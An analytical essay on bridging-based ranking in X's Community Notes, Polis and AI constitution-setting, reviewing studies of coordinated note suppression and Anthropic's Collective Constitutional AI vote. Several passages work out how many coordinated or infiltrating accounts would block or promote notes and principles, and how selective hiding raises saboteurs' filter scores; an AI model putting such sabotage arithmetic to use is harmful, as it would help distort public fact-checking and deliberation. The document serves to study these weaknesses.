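This happens because the filter scores raters only on notes that end up "helpful" or "not helpful". Suppose a bad rater has valid ratings on 20 notes. She honestly rejected 12 poor ones, which ended up "not helpful", and dishonestly rejected eight good ones, which ended up "helpful". Her score is 12 out of 20, or 0.60, so the filter drops her. If enough people like her keep four of the good notes at "needs more ratings", those four no longer count. Her score rises to 12 out of 16, or 0.75, and all her ratings enter the second fit. Each good note that the bad raters hide raises their scores, which helps them hide the next one.

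In the coordinated case, most of the raters the filter removed were honest, even when it caught many of the bad ones. When Truong and colleagues switched the filter off, the results of coordinated sabotage hardly changed.

They suggest looking instead for raters who undervalue published notes. A sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side could also be a warning sign. But the algorithm's estimate of a note's position is often wrong, so a platform would need an independent way to tell which side a note is on.

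### How far the simulation applies to X

One-fifth of the contributors in X's data would be about 230,000 people, but a group with only a few targets needs far fewer. On an average simulated note, 20% of the ratings is about 18, which a few dozen people who agree on which notes to reject could supply. The percentages are therefore a fair guide to the effort needed to silence one side across the whole platform, but they greatly overstate the effort needed to hide a particular note.

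Other assumptions make the bad raters too effective. The researchers assigned them at random, so in an evenly divided population about half of those who target one side's notes appear to belong to that side. As the calculation above shows, these raters do more damage per vote than raters from the opposite side, whom the model expects to reject those notes. A real party's supporters would mostly be on the opposite side from the notes they target. The simulated bad raters also know exactly how helpful each note is, while real ones would have to guess.

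The paper describes only one safeguard, the rater filter. It reports no test of whether X's detection of correlated raters or its check on solicited ratings would have changed the results. The simulated system also displayed about 20% of notes when nobody was cheating, while X displays roughly 10%. The study is therefore good evidence that the core formula and its filter can't withstand a large minority of saboteurs, but it doesn't predict how many people it would take to break Community Notes on X.

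The closest real-world figure for suppression comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X has sued. Truong and colleagues cite its 2024 finding that for 74% of the misleading posts with accurate notes, the notes were never shown to users. That figure includes notes hidden for any reason, including a lack of ratings.

### What happens after a note appears

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, tracked real notes after X displayed them. Between November 2022 and July 2024, X displayed 43,782 of the 437,396 notes in their data, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared.

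Notes on political posts had about 18% higher odds of disappearing than notes on other posts. The odds were about 22% higher when the post's author had a verified account, and about 16% lower when the author leaned right rather than left.

Displaying a note changed who rated it and how they rated it. The number of ratings per quarter of an hour rose by 39% when a note was displayed. The increase was 90% for notes that later disappeared and 17% for notes that stayed up. Most of the new ratings were favourable, even for the notes that disappeared.

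To see who objected, Chuai and colleagues compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's writer. Raters with similar records gave 26.5% of the ratings in the four hours before and after a note was displayed, and raters with opposing records gave 7.9%. Once the note was visible, similar raters became more supportive and opposing raters became more negative. On notes that later disappeared, the opposing raters' balance of favourable over unfavourable ratings fell by 0.083 every 15 minutes, compared with 0.011 on notes that stayed visible.

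Chuai and colleagues then reran X's algorithm without the ratings that opposing raters had cast after the notes were displayed. Scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. The researchers conclude that notes disappear more because of partisan or strategic rating than because of their quality.

The rerun supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that a small group of opposing raters contributed a good deal to the disappearances, but a bridging rule is supposed to respond to opposing raters. Leaving them out shows what a note's score would be without their ratings, but it doesn't show whether those ratings were wrong. The notes that disappeared also had lower scores and more polarised support, so many were probably close to the threshold when they appeared and fell below it as more people rated them.

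Better evidence of partisanship comes from the sources that the notes cited. Opposing raters marked down notes with high-quality sources and notes with politically neutral ones, which would be surprising if they were mainly filtering out poor notes. But a good source doesn't guarantee a fair note, and the researchers accept that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

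Chuai and colleagues report that Allen, Martel and Rand found in 2022 that contributors to the early programme were more likely to rate a note unhelpful if its writer came from the other party, a bias that doesn't require raters to organise.

### How much depends on the most active raters

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million raters up to December 2025 and found that 20% of raters had cast about 80% of the ratings. Busy raters also keep returning to the same authors, so the number of different authors whose posts they deal with levels off at about 428, compared with 970 if they chose at random.

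To measure raters' political leaning, the researchers used notes on posts by people whom earlier work had labelled as Democrats or Republicans. Approving a note that calls a Democrat's post misleading counts as a Republican-leaning signal, and rejecting it counts as a Democratic-leaning one. A rater's score is the number of Republican-leaning signals minus the number of Democratic-leaning ones, divided by the total. It runs from −1 for consistently Democratic to +1 for consistently Republican. The average score was −0.08, close to balanced. The most active tenth of raters fell into two widely separated camps, with a shift towards the Republican one.

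This score can make a fair-minded rater look partisan because it mixes what people choose to rate with how they judge it. For example, someone who approves only accurate notes, but rates only notes on false posts by Democrats, gets +1. Still, the scores show that the most active raters are the least likely to police both parties equally.

Nudo and colleagues then removed the most active raters and reran X's code. Without the top ten, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (about 3%) were no longer displayed. Without the top 10,000, the set of notes with "not helpful" status overlapped only 69% with the original set. The paper describes these 10,000 people as about 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is about 0.8%.

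Three per cent is a large effect for ten people, but most of these notes presumably fell below the threshold because they had lost support, so the ten had been helping to publish them rather than blocking them. The researchers also didn't test the effect of removing an equal number of ratings at random, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from losing these particular people and how much from having less data. The result is still relevant to blocking, because it shows that many notes are close enough to the threshold for a few very active raters to decide whether they are published. X's check on its most active raters only delays such notes.

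### Organised groups on X

The best-documented political case comes from the 2024 British general election. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found five accounts that worked to remove notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts linked to the Conservative Party. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election. The group voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. It also wrote notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words.

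The repeated wording and shared targets are strong evidence that the accounts worked together. Indicator could not establish who ran them, and neither the Conservatives nor X answered its questions. Indicator also acknowledges that some of the group's arguments were correct and some of its attempts failed.

Whether the group changed the outcome is less certain. Notes on the targeted tweets lost their "helpful" status more often than usual, which Indicator takes as a sign that even a small group can be fairly effective. Five votes could tip a note close to the threshold. But in the example above, five open opponents lower the intercept only from 0.47 to 0.44, and many other people were rating notes on the prime minister's tweets during an election. The group probably removed some notes, but other Conservative supporters may well have removed more.

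CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), a report by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, describes another case, involving a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra with more than 160,000 subscribers. In March 2025 the X account of the same name claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine. A note refuting this became visible after about three hours. The channel then openly asked its subscribers to rate the note "not helpful", and about 24 hours later the note lost its helpful status.

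The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and another one. The appeals and the order of events in the Kennedy case are well documented, but the appeals' effect is unclear because nobody outside X knows how many subscribers were Community Notes contributors or how they voted. The appeal in the Kennedy case may well have worked, but the disappearance of a single note is weak evidence, since nearly a third of displayed notes in Chuai and colleagues' data disappeared anyway.

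Other accusations have much less evidence behind them. In *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’* (2024), the conservative outlet The Federalist accused Kamala Harris's presidential campaign of using a Discord server to direct volunteers against unwelcome notes. Notes on the campaign account's posts very rarely became visible, but ordinary disagreement could produce the same result, and notes on other well-known partisans' posts rarely appeared either. Without independent confirmation, it is impossible to say whether any organised voting changed the outcome.

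Elon Musk has made the opposite complaint, that organised groups get bad notes published. The Washington Examiner's *Musk accuses governments of manipulating X Community Notes* (2025) quotes him as saying that governments and "legacy media" were increasingly gaming the system. He was responding to a dispute over a note that gave Volodymyr Zelensky an approval rating of 57%, and CJR's *Will Elon Musk Break with Community Notes?* (2025) pointed out that he offered no evidence. In India, The Mooknayak's *The Dark Side of X's Fact-Checking* alleged that coordinated groups were placing abusive notes on posts by senior ministers. If so, they got notes published, which is harder than blocking them, but abusive notes on ministers' posts don't by themselves prove coordination.

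### Deadlock without a campaign

One side can also block notes without anyone organising it. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, a false rumour spread from anonymous accounts to the polling company Rasmussen and then to the president of the United States. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta counted 60 proposed notes on posts that spread the rumour. None of the notes became visible, though 51 were accurate. Eight others argued without proof that the rumour was true.

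Social Media Lab's NoteTracker classified nearly all of these notes as having raters who disagreed, rather than too few ratings. For several days, a sizeable group that believed the rumour or disliked the corrections could effectively block them. DiResta's figures clearly show the deadlock, but it could have arisen without coordination.

Partisanship may not explain every stalled note. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) examines whether raters avoid claims that take effort to check. When a claim was harder to check, raters were more likely to complain that the note missed key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect, biased or badly sourced. The effect was small, but it suggests that some notes stall because a complicated claim is hard to refute completely in a short text.

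### Meta, TikTok and Polis

Less evidence exists for other platforms. Truong and colleagues used X's code because neither Meta nor TikTok gives researchers access to its data or algorithm. A group like the five British accounts could be operating on Facebook or TikTok, and outsiders would have no ratings to search for it.

Because of this danger, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta initially not offer notes in countries with a history of large-scale disinformation networks, and not introduce them during a crisis or a long conflict. It warned that armed groups or governments might game the ratings, while people without safety or a stable internet connection couldn't take part to oppose them. These warnings aren't evidence that anyone has manipulated Meta's notes.

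There seems to be no well-documented case in which organised voting changed a result on Polis, even in Taiwan, where government use of the platform has been most prominent. Participants can't reply to one another, which removes one way to troll. Trolls can still vote in bad faith or submit provocative statements, which moderators have to catch.

The public complaints about Polis are different because they criticize honest results and don't suggest that anybody rigged them. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a Dutch civic association that gave up on the tool after one experiment. Its leader, Rogier de la Rive Box, objected that the "consensus" statements had no connection with one another, so he couldn't see what the participants had agreed on. Connor argues more generally that Polis treats a pattern in the votes as if it were an agreement people had reached by talking.

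The lack of known attacks on Polis is only weak evidence that it resists manipulation. Most Polis consultations are short and get far less scrutiny than X, and many are only advisory, so people have less reason to attack them and are less likely to notice an attack. Attackers would have more reason to target a consultation whose result binds a government or a company.

### Why honest and organised refusal look alike

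X's data records how people rated a note and when, but not why they chose that rating or who asked them to. If twenty supporters of a politician rate a critical note on her post "not helpful", the data would contain the same twenty ratings whether they decided on their own or were asked to in a group chat.

A sudden wave of hostile ratings doesn't prove that raters are coordinating. Chuai and colleagues found that ratings surge whenever a note goes on display, because many more people can see it. Raters who reject the same notes may not be coordinating either. Nudo and colleagues found that busy raters keep returning to the same authors, so two strangers who follow the same politicians will often reject the same notes.

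Investigators therefore rely on other traces. Indicator relied on notes with identical wording and accounts active almost only during the election, and the Tow Center relied on the Telegram messages. A careful group would organise in private and avoid copying text, so the known cases are probably those of less careful groups, and their number is a poor guide to how often suppression happens.

A detector that uses only ratings lacks these traces, so it can't catch careful groups without also discarding the ratings of honest partisans, whose objections a bridging rule is designed to consider. Steve Nowottny, editor of the British fact-checking site Full Fact, told Indicator that partisan opposition might hide useful notes "whether coordinated or not".

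Some of Shadow of Ezra's subscribers may have believed the story about Jacqueline Kennedy. If so, their ratings were honest even though they took part in brigading. Even with a full record of the Telegram messages, X would have to decide, as a matter of principle, whether an honest rating should count for less because someone had asked for it.

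## Which statements a bridging score favours

Coordinated raters and infiltrators rely on votes to manipulate a bridging score, but an author can raise the score through wording alone, by writing something that nobody objects to.

In the first worked example, group A has 70 members, group B has 30, and statement Q leads with a product of 0.35. Suppose someone adds the statement "The final decision should be fair to everyone it affects", and 63 members of A and 27 of B sincerely approve it. Its product is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, so it beats Q. If the organisers publish only the top five statements, five platitudes like this one would keep Q off the list. A search for fake accounts or correlated votes would find nothing wrong.

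How well this works depends on what voters are asked. In Polis, they say whether they agree with a statement, and it is easy to agree with a platitude. Community Notes contributors rate whether a note is helpful, and even an accurate note can be unhelpful. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that in March 2022 Twitter stopped giving a status to notes that defended a post as accurate, because contributors often rated them unhelpful on the grounds that the post didn't need a note. Twitter started scoring these notes again later that year, but X still doesn't display them.

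### Whether vague wording wins over opponents

A vague statement can avoid objections because each side can read its own policy into it. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (October 2026), Dong, Thorburn and colleagues tested whether this works. They call a statement ambiguous if people disagree about what it would permit in particular cases.

For each case, raters say whether the statement permits it and whether the statement prohibits it. A "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second counts as 1, the reverse as 0, and any other pair of answers as 1/2. The ambiguity score for that case is 4x(1 − x), where x is the average over all raters. If 27 of 30 raters think the statement permits the case and three think it prohibits it, the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.36. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when raters split evenly, and also when the statement is so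 empty that they all answer "no" to both questions. Raters might do that for "The university affirms its commitment to truth", one of the policies the researchers wrote for their test with human raters.

The researchers applied this measure to 1,176 statements from four Polis conversations, one about Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Language models invented the cases and played the raters. To test whether vagueness helped, the researchers compared ambiguity with bridging scores for the 413 statements that at least a fifth of each opinion group had responded to. The bridging score was the lower of the two groups' approval rates. None of the conversations showed a stable tendency for ambiguous statements to score higher, and in the one about energy they tended to score slightly lower.

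The approval rates left out people who passed, whereas Polis counts a pass as a vote. If people tend to pass on statements they can't interpret, Polis's score would penalize vague statements more than this study's approval rates did.

Dong and colleagues also used data from British participants who had discussed political questions in groups of four or five. The Habermas machine drafted statements for each group, and the members rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. The analysis covered only groups that began with at least one supporter and one opponent of the proposal. When statements were more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more were neutral or agreed slightly. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so ambiguity made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

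The study is good evidence against a large benefit from vagueness, but a moderate one could have gone undetected. In a separate test on 20 university speech policies, the simulated raters' ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with human raters' scores. If the simulated raters were no more accurate on the Polis statements, a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and bridging would be measured as about 0.14. With 63 to 133 statements per conversation in the bridging comparison, a correlation that small could be due to chance. The data are also observational, and most Polis participants were presumably trying to express a view rather than maximise a score.

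A statement can also avoid objections by being trivial rather than vague. "Buses should keep to their timetable" is clear, and almost everyone would approve of it. The study doesn't test whether such statements crowd out more useful ones.

### Notes written to win broad support

In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an author writes a note to get a high bridging score. Their system combines several proposed Community Notes on a post into one that raters on both sides should find helpful.

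For each post, a language model writes 100 candidate notes. A second model, trained on public Community Notes ratings, predicts how raters who differ in position and leniency would judge each candidate. The system simulates a jury of randomly chosen raters and applies the Community Notes formula to their predicted ratings. It also rejects candidates that seem biased or speculative, exceed 280 characters, or contain links that the original notes did not. The remaining candidate with the highest score becomes the Supernote.

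In one example, a post claimed that President Biden had promised to cancel medical debt if re-elected. One of the three proposed notes said that he had no authority to do so, another insisted that he wouldn't, and the third said that his administration planned to remove medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote included the points about his authority and the credit-report plan but left out the prediction.

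The researchers then recruited 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and showed each of them 12 posts from a pool of 100. Every post had at least three proposed notes, none of which had become visible. Participants compared the Supernote with the best existing note without knowing which was which.

| | Supernote | Best existing note |
|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
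| Share of comparisons in which participants preferred it | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Average Community Notes score | 0.32 | 0.24 |

In a follow-up, 20 participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time. Choosing by predicted approval therefore helped beyond the language model's writing alone.

The score did improve, but the average Supernote still fell short of the 0.40 needed for display. The researchers had used only posts whose Supernotes scored above 0.40 with the simulated jury, so the simulation was too optimistic, at least for these participants. With only about five ratings per note, individual Supernotes' scores are rough.

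Participants thought these notes had better sources, more of the important context and a less argumentative tone. Pursuing broad approval seems to have made the notes more informative, which is the best argument for letting writers aim at a bridging score.

But De and colleagues measured whether people found the notes helpful, not whether they were accurate. The system checked that links worked, but not that the pages supported the claims. Someone who wants to spread a slanted claim could use the same method to generate a hundred versions and submit the one with the highest predicted score. The simulated jury would give that score to the most acceptable version, even if the claim was false.

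### Why controversial topics sink

Social media feeds often rank posts about different subjects against each other. A post about baking can please both sides more easily than even a fair post about abortion, so a bridging score may reward authors for avoiding contentious subjects.

In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) analysed data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. They found that a simple version of bridging can raise the quality of the top-ranked websites, but can also push down pages about controversial topics. The two effects may be connected, since a ranking with less politics might also contain fewer low-quality partisan sites.

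A ranking that mostly hides divisive topics does little to reward people who discuss them well, which is a problem for the original aim of bridging. In his Belfer Center report, Ovadya wanted platforms to reward positive interactions between diverse audiences "including around divisive topics".

Milli and colleagues suggest that a platform may need to take topic into account when it applies bridging if it wants to keep a range of topics in view. One way is to compare each item only with others on the same topic. Suppose two recipes have bridging scores of 0.80 and 0.60, and two articles about abortion have scores of 0.35 and 0.05. A single ranking puts both recipes first. But the higher-scoring recipe is only 0.10 above the recipe average of 0.70, while the higher-scoring abortion article is 0.15 above its topic's average of 0.20. Ranking by this difference puts that article first.

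Topic-by-topic ranking requires someone to define the topics and decide how much space to give each. It also gives authors a new way to game the ranking. For example, a recipe that mentions abortion in passing and scores 0.75 would easily outrank serious articles on abortion if the platform classified it under that topic.

Community Notes has a similar problem, although its notes must pass a threshold rather than compete for places. It applies the same threshold to every subject, and notes about scams pass far more often than notes about presidential candidates. A lower threshold for politics would show more political notes, but the additional ones would have weaker support across the divide.

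### What choosing statements one at a time leaves out

Bridging-based ranking scores each statement separately, regardless of what else is on the list, so it can leave out a concern that is vital to one group and unimportant to everyone else.

Suppose a town holds a consultation about its buses and will publish five of six statements. The 100 participants fall into two opinion groups of 50, each including ten wheelchair users. Five of the statements ask for improvements such as cheaper fares and longer hours. The 80 participants who don't use wheelchairs approve all five, but the wheelchair users, who can't board the buses, approve none of them. The sixth statement asks for ramps. All 20 wheelchair users approve it, and the other 80 participants pass because it doesn't affect them.

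Ignoring pseudo-counts, each of the first five statements scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the request for ramps scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Nobody opposes ramps, but on Polis a pass lowers the agreement rate as much as a "disagree" does. Using the minimum instead of the product gives the same order, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Putting the wheelchair users in their own opinion group wouldn't help, because all six statements would then score close to zero and the request for ramps would still come last. Either way, a fifth of the participants would approve nothing on the published list.

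Proportional selection judges the list as a whole. One version, justified representation, applies to any group of people who all approve the same statement and are numerous enough to deserve a place on the list, which with five places means at least a fifth of the participants. At least one member of each such group must approve something on the list. The 20 wheelchair users are numerous enough, so the list without ramps breaks the rule. Replacing any one of the first five statements with the request for ramps fixes this, and every participant then approves something on the list.

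Justified representation is a weak guarantee because an approval doesn't record how much a statement matters to the voter. If the wheelchair users mildly approved of cheaper fares, the list without ramps would satisfy the rule. They could get ramps back onto the list by pretending to reject the other five statements, so proportional selection can also reward misreporting.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared several selection rules on real votes from Remesh. Around 300 Americans had answered questions about protest and voted on one another's answers, and Remesh had predicted the missing votes. The bridging rule scored each answer by its lowest approval rate in any political group, with groups based on how liberal or conservative participants said they were. The main measure of representation was the share of people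 who approved none of the selected answers.

On controversial questions, choosing the answers with the most approvals left at least as many people unrepresented as choosing at random. Bridging consistently left fewer people unrepresented than counting approvals, but usually more than the proportional rules. The differences were largest when the list was very short. Bridging found the answers with the broadest support across political groups, as it is designed to, while the proportional rules chose answers with about as much cross-group support as those chosen by counting approvals.

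Hafid and colleagues' own version did best on lists of two or three answers. It divides participants evenly among the selected answers and avoids near-duplicates. The general pattern also appeared in data from a British citizens' assembly. But only two of the six American questions counted as controversial. The researchers also applied every rule to votes people had already cast, so they couldn't observe how people would vote if they knew the rule.

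Proportional selection is much easier for an open brigade to exploit than bridging is. In the bus example, someone could add 25 accounts that approve one extreme statement and nothing else. These accounts would make up a fifth of the 125 participants, so justified representation would require the organisers to publish that statement. Under a bridging rule, the same accounts would gain almost nothing by voting openly with one side. Unless the organisers can tell a brigade from a sincere minority, a proportional rule will give both a place on the list.

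### Whether agreement across groups tracks accuracy

Approval from a second, opposing group adds evidence that a claim is true only if the two groups tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each side accepts 80% of true notes and 40% of false ones. If the two sides judge independently, both accept 64% of true notes but only 16% of false ones. A true note is then four times as likely as a false one to get both sides' approval, but only twice as likely to get one side's. If both sides make the same mistakes, the second side's approval adds no information and the ratio stays at two.

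Some evidence suggests that raters reward quality. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that contributors rated notes with trustworthy sources as more helpful, but this doesn't show that those notes were more accurate.

Wack and Warren make a more direct comparison, using 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to check a post. They looked up the Community Notes on those posts. Notes calling a post misleading became visible 27.5% of the time if Grok had judged the post false, and 15.5% if it had judged the post true. The difference is in the right direction but modest for a system that corrects misleading posts.

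Grok's verdicts are an imperfect standard. In an earlier study that Wack and Warren cite, an older version of Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker on 57.9% of posts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Random errors by Grok would make Community Notes look less accurate than it is. But Grok might have relied on notes that were already visible, which would make the two systems agree more than they should. A literally true post can still mislead, so some of the notes on posts that Grok judged true may have been justified.

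Community Notes contributors may also be less independent than the model assumes. *Trust the crowd* points out that a crowd's combined judgement is reliable only if its members think independently and reflect the wider population. It cites evidence that fact-checking on X is concentrated among heavy users who follow partisan outlets on several sides. These users can disagree about politics but still rely on much of the same information.

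A mistake that both sides share would pass the bridging test. For much of the twentieth century, doctors and the public blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, until researchers in the 1980s identified a bacterium as a major cause. Suppose someone had posted in 1975 that an infection causes ulcers, and Community Notes had existed then. A note "correcting" the post might have seemed helpful to 80% of raters in each political camp. With a global average of 0.17 and the usual penalties, the note's intercept would be about 0.55 and its position 0, so X would display it. If a doctor had correctly rejected the note before it appeared, the rater filter would count that rating against her.

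This can happen without any manipulation. Adding more lines of disagreement to the model would help only if one of them separated the people who were right from those who were wrong.

Defenders of bridging can reply that a widely accepted mistake isn't a failure of the score, because bridging was not meant to measure truth. *Bridging Systems* (Thorburn, 2024), a summary of Thorburn's framework with Ovadya, describes bridging as building mutual understanding and trust across divides. Wojcik and colleagues likewise judged their rule partly by whether people with different political affiliations found its notes helpful.

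This reply is convincing for most Polis consultations, where people vote on what a government should do and no expert could mark the answers right or wrong. It is less convincing for Community Notes. X shows notes as corrections to misleading posts, and its surveys measured whether notes changed what readers believed. Broad appeal makes a wrong note more harmful, because readers on both sides are likely to believe it. Expert review could catch some of these errors, but it would give a small group the power to decide what is true, and Twitter created the system to avoid that.

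## Choosing the principles of an AI constitution by bridging

Like most Polis consultations, choosing an AI system's principles depends mainly on what people want, not on facts that an expert could check. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used Polis's bridging score to choose such principles. It partnered with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They believe it produced the first language model trained on principles that members of the public had chosen together.

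### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

An AI constitution is a written list of principles that developers use to train an AI model or judge its answers. In Anthropic's method, the model writes two responses to a prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. Anthropic trains a preference model on many of these choices, then uses its scores to guide the rest of the training. Anthropic's employees wrote Claude's constitution themselves, drawing on sources such as the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

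For the experiment, a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, though not in race. Participants had to say they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this filter, participants were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The filter probably left the sample with too many people interested in AI. Huang and colleagues thought it would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than the one they set.

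Participants voted on proposed rules for a chatbot and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275.

Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The groups' published sizes, 708 and 386, add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants. Anthropic's 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI*, which has the same title as the paper, explains that the published picture of the groups uses the raw data, from which the researchers later removed invalid participants. Neither the post nor the paper gives the corrected sizes. The reported average of 34 votes per person also fits the raw data better, since 38,252 votes come to about 35 each for 1,094 people and 38 each for 1,002.

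The researchers ranked the 275 statements by group-informed consensus, the product of the two groups' agreement rates. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. By the researchers' count, Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they went down the ranking until they had 95 ideas from the public. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which fewer than half of the statements reached. About 85% agreement in each group gives that score.

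The researchers then merged overlapping statements and rewrote each one as an instruction to the grader model, which left 75 principles. They judged that about half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

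### How the trained models compared

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution, using the same data and settings for both. The last two rows of the table show Elo scores, which are ratings calculated from people's choices between pairs of responses.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language test (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
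| School maths test (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The main difference was in social bias. The BBQ test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. The public model had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions, and the reduction was especially large for disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain the disability result. Anthropic calls the overall difference clear but small, and with only one model per constitution, some of it could be chance variation in training.

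Other results were less favourable to the public constitution. The 22-point gap in harmlessness means people would choose the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The paper describes this difference as barely statistically significant, while the post reports no significant difference. On a set of opinion-poll questions, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans than the other model's were, whatever the Americans' politics. The researchers think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, in keeping with its principles on impartiality.

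These tests show that a developer can train a usable model on principles from the public. But nobody trained a third model on the statements with the most approvals overall, so the tests can't show what bridging added.

### What protected the vote

Neither account reports any attempt to manipulate the vote, and the researchers did not test how well it would resist one. Recruitment probably gave the most protection, because nobody could join through a public link. An organiser could have used fake accounts only if the survey company had invited them.

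The 30-vote minimum applied only to people who wanted to add a statement. It reduced duplicates and nonsense, but would hardly slow a determined organiser. At ten seconds a vote, the figure Selvam and colleagues used for Community Notes, an account would reach the minimum in five minutes. Those votes would also give Polis enough history to place the account in an opinion group.

Moderators checked the statements but not the votes. They could stop someone from flooding the list with copies of one proposal, but they could not tell whether a person who agreed with it was sincere.

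The bridging score kept the larger group, which had about 65% of the participants, from outvoting the smaller one. For example, a statement with 86% agreement in each group would pass, but one with 95% in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one would fail, although overall approval is about the same.

The score probably changed the outcome for only a few statements, since most were uncontroversial. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. The median was 0.25, the value for a statement on which 80% agree, 5% disagree and 15% pass. A plain count of approvals would rank many such statements in much the same order as the score does.

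### If anyone could have joined

The following calculation illustrates how an open version might have fared. It uses the published group sizes, leaves out pseudo-counts and keeps the cut-off at 0.723. It assumes an organiser's accounts vote enough like the smaller group for Polis to place them in it.

A principle with 95% agreement in the larger group needs about 76% (0.723/0.95) in the smaller one. If all 386 members of the smaller group have voted on it and only half, 193, agree, the organiser needs about 422 infiltrating accounts to raise agreement to 76%.

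But no statement drew nearly that many votes. The 38,252 votes average about 139 for each of the 275 statements, and about 49 of those would come from the smaller group. At that average, about 54 infiltrators would be enough.

| Real votes from the smaller group | Infiltrators needed to promote the principle at 95% and 50% | Infiltrators needed to block a principle at 90% in both groups |
|---|---|---|
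| 386 | 422 | 47 |
| 49 | 54 | 6 |

As on Community Notes, blocking is much easier than promoting. A principle that 90% of each group accept scores 0.81. If only 49 real members have voted on it, six hostile accounts in the smaller group can bring it below the cut-off.

In practice, an infiltrator might have to vote on many other statements before the right one appeared, because Polis decides which statements each participant sees. A very large influx could also change how Polis divides the participants into groups. Still, one person with a few free days could run 54 accounts, and the product rule would not have stopped them. In the recruited version, the organiser would have had to control about 5% of the participants to get 54 people into the vote.

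### Decisions outside the vote

Whoever runs such a process can shape the constitution without fake accounts. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their choices in unusual detail. They also published the data and code, so outsiders can check how different choices would have changed the constitution.

The organisers started the conversation with 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. According to both accounts, these are unlikely to have made a material difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them. Yet nine of the 21, including the rules against threatening users and endorsing torture, reappear among the final 75 principles, alone or merged with public statements, so a noticeable part of the "public" constitution began as the organisers' text. The seeds' success rate was unremarkable, so this doesn't show that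 voters favoured them, and participants might well have proposed some of the same ideas. Several contentious seeds, such as one asking the AI to be obedient to the user, did not make the final list.

Moderation removed far more statements than the bridging score did. CIP moderated alone, using criteria set in advance, and rejected statements that were hateful, meaningless, repetitive, irrelevant or technically infeasible. Some of these decisions involved judgement, such as removing "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but it meant participants never decided whether they would want an AI system to do so. A biased moderator could use the same criterion to keep an unwelcome proposal from voters, so that it never received a bridging score.

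Huang and colleagues set the cut-off to match the 95 ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, because they expected training to work better with a list of familiar size. If they had matched its 58 principles instead, fewer public statements would have passed. A quota of ideas also means that each near-unanimous platitude added displaces another statement. The final list includes instructions for the grader model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most acceptable" and the one that is "most worthwhile". Few people would object to these instructions, but they give little guidance on how the model should behave.

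Such principles can still affect training, because the grader model interprets them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) discusses an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on a single instruction to do what is good for humanity behaved fairly well, though specific principles gave the researchers finer control. The risk is that the grader model's interpretation of "good" comes from its training data. Voters who approve a vague principle therefore leave much of the decision to the model.

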